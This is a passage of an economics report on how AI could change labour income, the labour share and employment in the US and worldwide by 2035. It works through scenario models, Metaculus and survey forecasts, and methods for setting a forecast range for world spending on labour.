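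If AI advanced that fast, a shortage of machines would probably keep growth well below 15 per cent and leave workers with less than in the main version. The substantial scenario has a milder form of the same problem, since its extra capital would cost more than a tenth of US output a year. Ten years would allow more time to build, so workers would fare better under the same amount of automation in 2036 than in 2030.

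Less impressive AI could also lower labour income. In one variant, firms use AI as much as in the substantial scenario, but it replaces people as completely as in the extreme one, and capital is scarce. Output is 7.2 per cent higher than it would be without AI, but total labour income is about 7 per cent lower, a loss equal to 4.3 per cent of output. Fully compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take 84 per cent of the gain in output.

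### Pay cuts or lost jobs?

When employers want less cognitive work, pay or employment can fall. In the main version of the model, the gap between actual pay for cognitive work and the pay at which everyone would find work halves each year. Korinek and colleagues chose this speed as a compromise, because employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, but people who lose a job and change occupation often accept 10 to 20 per cent less.

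The next table shows how much this speed matters in the extreme scenario. The last column is average pay multiplied by the number of people in work.

| How quickly the gap in pay closes | Pay in cognitive jobs | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Output | Total labour income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −42% | 2.6% | +37% | +2% |
| By half each year (main version) | −11% | 17.9% | +32% | about 0 |
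| By a quarter each year | −3% | 21.7% | +31% | −1% |
| By a tenth each year | +3% | 24.0% | +29% | −1% |

In the first row, nearly all cognitive workers have jobs but earn little more than half what they would have without AI. In the last row, a quarter have no job and the rest earn slightly more than they would have without AI. Yet total labour income differs by only about four percentage points between the two rows. Whether employers cut pay or jobs therefore has little effect on the forecast of total spending on labour, so uncertainty about unemployment widens the range less than one might expect.

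The table also shows that job loss slows growth. With the same AI, output is about 7 percentage points lower when pay adjusts slowly, because people who could be building houses are looking for office jobs.

The real loss could be larger than the model estimates, because people who lose their jobs spend less, which can cost others their jobs, and the model leaves this out. It also leaves out business cycles, financial crises and government policy.

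Job loss could also reduce the saving that pays for new machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) points out that part of this saving comes from workers, so if automation cuts their income quickly enough, it can reduce the money available for further automation. The paper calls the point at which income from machines pays for all further automation, without workers' savings, "breakaway".

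In the US this danger seems small, because the owners of capital tend to save more of their income than workers do. If $100 moved from people who save 5 per cent to people who save 30 per cent, total saving would rise by $25. A fall in spending is the more serious risk to growth, at least for a few years. A political reaction against AI is another risk, and Jason Draho, a strategist at the bank UBS, expects politics to limit how far workers' share can fall.

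### What the American public expects

In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults what they thought AI would be able to do, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, how often it would replace workers, and how long those workers would take to find a new job. Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model to estimate growth and unemployment, so respondents didn't have to forecast either themselves.

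The median answers were close to the substantial scenario, and imply growth of 5.3 per cent a year by 2030, a labour share of 57.2 per cent and unemployment of 4.6 per cent. The middle half of respondents gave answers that imply growth of 3 to 10 per cent. According to Anthropic, about one in ten respondents gave answers in line with the extreme scenario.

This is weak evidence that the substantial scenario is likely. Only 3,259 people answered every question needed for the calculation, and the result depends heavily on how the researchers converted answers into numbers. They showed respondents a list of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and counted how many each person expected AI to master by 2030. The median was six, which they converted to 71 per cent of cognitive work.

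When the survey asked people in cognitive jobs about their own work, the median answer was that AI would be able to do 27 per cent of it. At that rate, AI could affect only 17 per cent of all work in the economy, less than in the modest scenario. People may know their own jobs better than they know the most advanced AI, or they may not want to believe that AI could replace them.

Respondents also disagreed about how much time AI already saves on tasks that suit it. About 30 per cent thought it saved none, while 49 per cent thought it at least halved the time.

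### What happens to pay when machines can do everything?

In Korinek and Suh's 2024 study, pay can rise for a long time as machines take over tasks, provided that capital grows fast enough to keep the remaining human work valuable. Pay collapses once machines can do everything. Restrepo (2025) describes an economy with equally capable AI in which pay persists, but Edhan and Hellman note that labour's share of income still approaches zero in that economy.

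Both outcomes are possible because the most a person could earn would depend on the cost of machines. If a machine can do any job, no employer will pay a person more per year than it costs to use the machine. Suppose a machine worker costs $15,000, the central estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu used, and its owner needs 40 per cent of that price each year to cover wear and earn a return. A person doing the same work could then earn no more than $6,000 a year. If the machine cost $150,000, the limit would be $60,000, and many people could earn about as much as they do now.

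In the second case the labour share would still shrink towards zero if the economy kept growing. If output per worker rose from $100,000 to $1 million while pay stayed at $60,000, the labour share would fall from 60 to 6 per cent. At 30 per cent growth this would take about nine years.

Pay would last only while replacing a person remained expensive. If computing kept getting cheaper at its recent pace, and a machine worker needed only computing, the $60,000 limit would fall to $6,000 in a little over eight years. A collapse in pay therefore seems the greater danger once machines can do everything, unless the economy runs short of chips, energy or robots.

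Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect computers and robots to become the scarce resource because, in their framework, AI can copy itself almost without limit. The share of income going to the owners of computers and robots then rises towards 100 per cent. They add that manual workers may do better than office workers for a time, if physical work proves harder to automate than mental work.

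Who owns the machines would then matter more than who has a job. The US Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for ownership of company shares.

In Edhan and Hellman's model, total labour income can shrink during the transition because fewer jobs remain, even while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. Average pay would then be a misleading measure of how workers as a group were doing, because it leaves out everyone who no longer has a job.

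These results hold only if machines can do every kind of work, including manual work, and there are enough of them to compete with people everywhere, so none is a forecast for 2036.

### How many jobs do forecasters expect to disappear?

As of October 2026, Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* forecast that US employment would be 1 per cent above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5 per cent below it in 2030 and 4 per cent below it in 2035. Official projections, which largely leave out AI, show employment growing by about 3 per cent over the decade. The gap of about 7 percentage points is a rough measure of AI's expected effect, though the Metaculus forecasts also allow for recessions and other shocks.

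The forecast for 2035 had been −3 per cent when Metaculus launched the hub. In that first round, forecasters expected employment to fall by 17.2 per cent in the most vulnerable occupations, such as software development and financial analysis, and to grow by 4.6 per cent in the least vulnerable, such as nursing. They also expected unemployment among new graduates to double to 12 per cent.

These medians don't show how much individual forecasters disagree, and the same is true of the growth forecasts. Ľuboš Saloky, one of the professional forecasters whom Metaculus pays to explain their reasoning, expected employment to fall by about 11 per cent by 2035. Another, Patrick Molgaard, expected AI to displace workers more slowly than its abilities would suggest. Even after digital cameras had made photo processing almost obsolete, employment in that trade took five years to halve.

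Forecasters also expect the working week to be nearly two hours shorter by 2035. With 4 per cent fewer people in work and a week of 36 hours instead of 38, total hours would fall by about 9 per cent. Real hourly pay would then have to rise by about 10 per cent, or about 1 per cent a year, to keep total spending on labour at its 2025 level.

Hourly pay has been growing at almost exactly this rate. In American businesses outside farming, it rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). If pay kept growing at that rate and the employment forecasts were right, total US spending on labour would be about the same in 2035 as in 2025. Metaculus forecasters expect wages to grow, but faster growth in output could easily change this calculation. Some of the lost hours may also never appear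 in the statistics, because people who finish early thanks to AI may stay at their desks and do something else, which forecasters call "dark leisure".

### Is the US labour share already falling because of AI?

American workers in businesses outside farming received 53.0 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. The Bureau first reported 52.8 per cent for the second quarter, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, but it has since revised its data, so the higher third-quarter figure is not a recovery.

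The Commerce Department, which uses a different measure, put employees' pay and benefits at 49.6 per cent of all US income, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. This year is on course to be the first since 1929 in which employees receive less than half. The department's figure is lower partly because it covers the whole economy and counts the income of the self-employed separately. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 60 per cent that Korinek and colleagues use as a conventional starting point.

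The labour share has fallen without mass unemployment. The US lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment was only 4 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Grim Jobs Report Offers Latest Evidence of ‘Economic Malpractice’ by Trump*. So far, the US looks more like the last row of the first table, in which the gains from growth go to the owners of capital, than an economy running out of work.

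The fall also began long before modern AI. Workers' share peaked at about 58 per cent in 1970, by the Commerce Department's measure. Economists have blamed cheaper computers, imports from countries such as China, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the rise of a few very profitable companies. Part of the fall comes from accounting, because partners in law firms and hedge funds often take their earnings as business profits, which the Commerce Department does not count as pay.

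Popular comparisons of pay and productivity exaggerate the fall in the labour share. Since the end of 2000, output per hour has risen by 66 per cent and hourly pay by 25 per cent after inflation. Taken literally, these figures would mean that the labour share had fallen by a quarter, but it has fallen by only about a seventh from its 1990s average. That average was 61.7 per cent, according to Scheid (2026) in *Labor share of economic growth hits new low*. Much of the difference between a quarter and a seventh arises because statisticians use different measures of inflation for pay and for output.

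The rapid fall in the labour share over the past few years is harder to explain. Using figures from before the latest data revision, Scheid reported that it had dropped from 55.3 to 54.1 per cent in a single year. That is about as fast as in the Anthropic Institute's "substantial" scenario, although output per hour is growing at only its usual rate.

Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, thinks AI is one reason, because companies are spending heavily on data centres and most of the returns go to shareholders. Anna Wong of Bloomberg Economics suspects that AI is also holding down pay. Hourly earnings rose by 3 per cent in the year to November, less than prices did, and Wong pointed to the difference in pay growth between goods and service industries. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, mostly blames workers' weak bargaining power.

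AI could lower the labour share even if it destroyed no jobs. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, points out that AI can do some of the work of highly paid people. Computer science graduates, for example, might still find jobs, but ones that pay less than they had hoped.

The AI boom could also lower the labour share without replacing any workers. Suppose workers receive $55 of every $100 of income, and chip companies then earn an extra $3 in profit. The labour share falls to 53.4 per cent, although nobody's pay has changed. Something like this has happened in the US. Corporate profits have risen to a record 13.2 per cent of domestic income, from an average of 9 per cent in the year before the pandemic, and technology companies employ few people for the profits they make. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about six times as much profit as Walmart last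 year with fewer than a tenth as many employees. Draho thinks competition could eventually reduce these profits, which would reverse part of the fall in the labour share.

Direct replacement of workers by AI probably explains only a small part of the recent fall in the labour share. Korinek and colleagues estimate that firms used AI for 1.4 per cent of all work in mid-2026. Even if AI did 90 per cent of that work without a person and created no new tasks, it would have lowered the labour share by less than 0.8 percentage points in total. Under the modest scenario's assumptions, the effect would be about 0.2 points. Their estimates of AI use are deliberately cautious, but AI would have to be doing several times as much work to explain most of a 1.2-point fall in one year.

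The pattern across industries also counts against AI as the main cause. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the labour share should be falling fastest in industries with a lot of office work. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found instead that it has been falling across all industries, much as it did around earlier recessions.

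## How wide is the range for what the world will pay for labour in ten years?

The world paid about $62 trillion for human work in 2025. This is world output of $118.2 trillion multiplied by a labour share of 52.6 per cent, the ILO estimate in the United Nations' *Reduced inequalities*. About 3.6 billion people had work, so the average was roughly $17,000 per worker.

The $62 trillion total covers more than take-home pay. The definition in Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) includes wages, benefits in kind, employers' social contributions, and the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their work. Customers, rather than employers, therefore pay some of the total.

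### How exact is the $62 trillion?

The self-employed make up almost half of the world's workforce, according to the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025), and nobody records how much of their income is pay for work. The OECD assumes that they earn as much per hour as employees. In a country where half of workers are self-employed, everyone works the same hours, and employees receive 30 per cent of output, this method gives a labour share of 60 per cent. If the self-employed earn only half as much as employees, the true share is 45 per cent.

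The ILO uses household surveys to estimate what the self-employed earn, which should be more accurate. But records of pay are poor for informal jobs, which have no contract or legal protection. These jobs made up 57.9 per cent of world employment in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Decent work and economic growth*. The resulting error in the dollar total is smaller than the example suggests, because most of these workers live in poorer countries, which produce less of the world's output.

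The choice of exchange rate makes a bigger difference. At purchasing power parity (PPP), world output was $210.3 trillion in 2025, so spending on labour was about $111 trillion, or $31,000 per worker.

Even the figure at market exchange rates changes between editions of the same forecast. From October 2025 to April 2026, the IMF raised its estimate of 2026 world output from $123.6 trillion to $126.3 trillion without changing its forecast of real growth for that year. That revision adds $1.4 trillion to estimated spending on labour.

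Inflation can also make future labour spend look larger than it is. The IMF projects world output of $158.4 trillion in 2031, which would mean labour spend of $83 trillion if labour's share of output did not change. About half of the increase from $62 trillion comes from higher prices and changes in exchange rates. At 2025 prices, labour spend in 2031 would be about $72 trillion.

The dollar figures below use 2025 prices and market exchange rates. If the world economy grows by 3 per cent a year and labour's share of income stays steady, spending on labour would reach $84 trillion in 2035. World growth is usually about half a percentage point lower at market exchange rates than at purchasing power parity, and growth of 2.5 per cent a year would give $80 trillion. The $4 trillion difference is small compared with the uncertainty about AI.

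### Human work and machine work

The world's wage bill is what employers pay people, which is different from what they would pay for the same work if a machine did it. People sometimes confuse the two by describing the wage bill as the potential market for AI.

Suppose firms pay people $10 trillion a year for work that AI can do at a fifth of the cost. If AI takes over all of it and customers buy the same amount of it, AI companies receive $2 trillion and customers save $8 trillion. People lose $10 trillion in pay for that work, but total spending on labour may fall much less, because customers can spend their savings on other things that people make or do. AI's revenue would match the lost pay only if customers bought five times as much of the work at the lower price.

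The opposite mistake is to count payments for AI as spending on labour. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for the US, labour income in 2030 is less than 1 per cent higher than it would be without AI. If a forecaster counted all of capital owners' extra income as payment for machine work, spending on "work" would appear 55 per cent higher.

### A range for output

Uncertainty about spending on labour starts with uncertainty about output. O'Neill and colleagues plotted five futures from published studies for world output per person up to 2050, including an intelligence explosion, human extinction and, as the most cautious, modest growth. They explain that the high estimates assume artificial general intelligence, which most economists do not expect. The estimates therefore form separate groups instead of clustering around an average, so a single bell curve describes them badly.

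A mixture of several growth regimes, each with its own chance, fits this situation better. As an illustration, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that growth averages 3 per cent a year for ten years, a 15 per cent chance that it averages 7 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance that it averages 20 per cent. Average output across the regimes is then:

0.80 × 1.34 + 0.15 × 1.97 + 0.05 × 6.19 ≈ 1.68 times today's output

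Steady growth of 5.3 per cent a year would give the same result, although median growth is 3 per cent and no regime on the list has that rate. These chances are made up, so the table shows some others.

| Chance of 3%, 7% and 20% growth | Median growth | Average output after ten years (start = 1) | Steady growth giving the same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 9%, 1% | 3% | 1.45 | 3.8% |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 3% | 1.68 | 5.3% |
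| 60%, 25%, 15% | 3% | 2.23 | 8.3% |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 7% | 2.56 | 9.9% |

Two forecasters could agree that median growth will be 3 per cent and still disagree by more than 50 per cent about average output, mostly because of the fastest regime. In the second row, that regime has a 5 per cent chance and means growth of 20 per cent. If that 5 per cent chance went to the slowest regime instead, the figure in the last column would fall to 3.7 per cent. If the fastest regime kept its 5 per cent chance but meant growth of 30 per cent, the figure would rise to 7.5 per cent.

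The mixture leaves out catastrophes, including O'Neill and colleagues' extinction scenario, in which spending on labour would be zero. It also excludes ordinary variation within each regime. Without AI, that variation has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points a year, which is small compared with the gaps between the regimes.

### Combining output with the labour share

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of output by the labour share into addition, so a standard formula gives the uncertainty in labour spend:

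variance of log labour spend = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ρab*

Here *a* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of output, and *b* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the labour share. The correlation *ρ* (rho) runs from −1 to 1. It is negative if the share tends to be low when output is high, and zero if the two are unrelated.

The 80, 15 and 5 per cent mixture gives an *a* of about 0.35, with four-fifths of the variance coming from the fastest regime. The assumed *b* of 0.20 for the labour share implies a 90 per cent range of roughly 38 to 73 per cent of output. That range is far wider than recent changes would suggest. The world labour share fell by only 0.4 percentage points between 2015 and 2025, so nearly all of the 0.20 reflects the possible effects of AI.

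If output and labour's share of it are independent, the standard deviation of log labour spend is √(0.35² + 0.20²), or 0.40. On a bell curve, 90 per cent of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, which converts back from logarithms to a factor of about 1.9. Dividing and multiplying the central estimate by 1.9 gives the two ends of the range. The table uses a central estimate of $84 trillion.

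| Correlation between output and labour share | Factor for the 90% range | Labour spend in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1.45 | $58–121 trillion |
| −0.5 | 1.65 | $51–138 trillion |
| 0 | 1.9 | $43–162 trillion |
| +0.3 | 2.1 | $40–176 trillion |

The range in dollars is more than twice as wide with a correlation of +0.3 as with one of −0.8, even though the uncertainty about output and about the share is the same in both rows.

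### Is the correlation negative or positive?

Automation makes the correlation negative, because it raises output while lowering the labour share. The ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2024) found this pattern in 36 mostly rich countries between 2003 and 2019. It used a statistical model to identify unexpected rises in productivity from new technology.

A typical rise of this kind increased output per hour by 2.1 per cent in the same year, as output rose by 1.4 per cent and hours worked fell by 0.7 per cent. The labour share fell by 0.3 percentage points and was still lower four years later, after hours had recovered. If workers initially receive about half of output, these figures mean total pay rose by roughly 0.8 per cent.

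The share therefore fell by about 4 per cent for every 10 per cent rise in output. With the standard deviations above, this implies a correlation of about −0.75. The study is useful evidence, but its estimates become less precise after the first year, and its labour share leaves out the self-employed. It also averages over all kinds of technology, and AI could replace workers more often than most earlier technologies did.

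Recessions push the correlation in the same direction. Profits usually fall faster than pay, so the labour share rises while output shrinks, as happened in 2008–10 and 2020. This effect usually disappears within a few years, so it matters less over a decade.

Other causes would make the correlation positive. In the Anthropic Institute's model, output and the labour share are both higher when firms can build machines easily. Both would also be higher if AI mostly helped workers and created new tasks for them. Growth and the labour share could both be low if firms used AI that replaced many people but saved little money.

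Growth in poorer countries can also raise the labour share. It rose in Central and Southern Asia between 2015 and 2025, according to the United Nations, while it fell in most other regions. South Asia's economy was growing quickly over that period.

Output and the labour share seem more likely to be negatively correlated over the next ten years, because automation is the main reason either might change dramatically. But a correlation of −0.8 leaves little room for the other causes, so −0.5 is also reasonable.

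### Five possible decades

The next table starts from labour spending of 100 and shows what different combinations would produce after ten years. The last column covers all income that is not pay for work, including profits, rent and taxes on production. This income was about $56 trillion in 2025.

| Growth per year | Labour share after ten years | Labour spend (start = 100) | Labour spend | All other income |
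|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | unchanged | 134 | $84 trillion | $75 trillion |
| 5% | one-fifth lower | 130 | $81 trillion | $111 trillion |
| 30% | falls from 52% to 5% | 133 | $82 trillion | about $1,550 trillion |
| 15% | one-quarter lower | 303 | $189 trillion | $290 trillion |
| 2% | 30% lower | 85 | $53 trillion | $91 trillion |

The top row is close to what happened in the last decade. World output grew by 33.5 per cent between 2014 and 2024, according to the ILO, while the labour share fell from 53.0 to 52.4 per cent. Total spending on labour therefore rose by about 32 per cent. Employment grew by 13.2 per cent, so average pay rose by about 17 per cent.

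The top three rows have almost the same labour spend but very different amounts of other income. In the third, other income is about 28 times as high as in 2025. A 5 per cent tax on it would raise $77 trillion a year, nearly as much as everyone earns from work.

In the fourth row, labour spend triples. This could happen if AI did a lot of work but the economy still needed people for tasks machines could not do, which would make those people scarce and well paid.

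In the last row, growth is a little below the official forecasts, and firms replace workers without making the economy much more productive. This could happen without a dramatic advance in AI. If employment grew by 10 per cent over the decade, average pay would fall by 22 per cent.

### Where the bell curve fails

The variance formula shows how much the correlation matters, but its ranges have the wrong shape. A bell curve centred on growth of 3 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 0.35, implies a one-in-five chance that world output will be smaller in ten years than today. None of the regimes in the mixture would produce such a fall. The same curve implies a chance of less than one in 100,000 that growth will be 20 per cent a year or more, while the mixture puts that chance at 5 per cent.

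A forecaster can avoid the problem by choosing possible labour shares separately for each growth regime. The table shows this for the 80, 15 and 5 per cent mixture. The chances and the changes in the labour share are again illustrative.

| Growth per year | Fall in labour share | Chance | Labour spend (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 2.5% | 62 |
| 3% | 25% | 5% | 101 |
| 7% | 40% | 5% | 118 |
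| 3% | 10% | 25% | 121 |
| 3% | none | 50% | 134 |
| 7% | 10% | 10% | 177 |
| 20% | 50% | 2.5% | 310 |

Leaving out the lowest and highest 5 per cent of outcomes gives a range of 101 to 177. Adding ordinary variation in growth widens it to about 97 to 190, or $60 trillion to $118 trillion. The formula gives a similar range with a correlation of −0.8, which is about the correlation in the table.

The best and worst outcomes for workers both come from the fastest growth. If the economy grows by 20 per cent a year, total spending on labour could triple or fall by more than a third over the decade, depending on how much work still needs people. At that growth rate, if labour's share of output fell by 78 per cent, to about 11 per cent, spending on labour would be the same as with 3 per cent growth and a steady share.

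Very fast growth therefore raises average labour spend much less than it raises average output. Across all the outcomes in the table, average output is 68 per cent higher than today, but average labour spend is only 35 per cent higher, almost the same as the 34 per cent rise in the most likely outcome.

### Common errors

Forecasters often get a range for total spending on labour by multiplying the low estimates for output and the labour share, then multiplying the high ones. With the standard deviations used above, this gives a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.9. That is too wide for a 90 per cent range, because the two are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction at once. If they are independent, the chance that both fall in their lowest 5 per cent is one in 400. Multiplying the extremes is correct only if their correlation is exactly 1.

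Multiplying averages also gives the wrong estimate of labour spend. In the table of seven outcomes, average output is 1.68 times today's level and the median labour share is at or just below its present level. Multiplying the two gives a rise in labour spend of more than 50 per cent, but this applies an ordinary labour share to the outcomes with extraordinary growth.

Another common mistake is to count the jobs that AI might affect and subtract their present pay. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, has said that AI will affect around 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, according to the Associated Press. Her figure includes jobs that AI will improve as well as those it will downgrade or eliminate. Subtracting 40 per cent of $62 trillion, or about $25 trillion, would wrongly treat the pay for all of them as lost.

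The ILO estimates that nearly one worker in four has some exposure to generative AI, and that 7.5 per cent of workers are highly exposed. If all the highly exposed workers lost their jobs and everyone had average pay, the direct loss of pay would be $4.7 trillion. This assumes that none finds other work and that nobody else's pay changes. If the economy grew by 3 per cent a year and the labour share ended 7.5 per cent lower, spending on labour would still rise by 24 per cent over the decade.

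Subtracting job losses from an estimate that already includes a lower labour share counts the same loss twice. Suppose the economy grows 5 per cent a year for ten years and the labour share falls by a fifth, partly because a tenth of jobs disappear. Spending on labour rises from 100 to 130. Taking off another 10 per cent for the lost jobs would give 117, but the fall in the labour share already includes them. Job losses should change the estimate again only if they also change output, for example because people without work spend less.

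Total spending on labour can stay the same while individual workers' pay changes. Suppose a quarter of workers earn half of all pay, and AI halves their earnings. If everyone else's pay rises by 50 per cent, the total does not change. Cognitive workers suffer a milder version of this in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario.

### What would narrow the range most?

Knowing future output would narrow the 90 per cent range for spending on labour much more than knowing the future labour share would. The table shows how much each would narrow it, based on the variance formula.

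| What the forecaster knows | Factor if output and share are independent | Factor if the correlation is −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.9 | 1.45 |
| The labour share in ten years | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Output in ten years | 1.4 | 1.2 |

If output and the labour share are negatively correlated, knowing output narrows the range for labour spending both directly and by giving a good idea of the labour share. Learning that the correlation was −0.8 instead of zero would also narrow the range, by almost as much as learning what output will be.

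The chance of very fast growth is the most useful thing to know about output. If this chance rises from 5 to 15 per cent in the table of seven outcomes, split evenly between the two possible labour shares, and the chance of the most likely outcome falls by the same 10 percentage points, the median stays at 134. But the 90 per cent range widens from 101–177 (about $63–110 trillion) to 62–310 (about $38–192 trillion).

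If very fast growth began, the labour share would become a more important unknown than the growth rate. At 20 per cent growth, spending on labour is five times as high with the larger labour share in the table as with the smaller one. A forecaster would then learn more from seeing which jobs still needed people, and whether pay in those jobs was rising, than from another estimate of growth.
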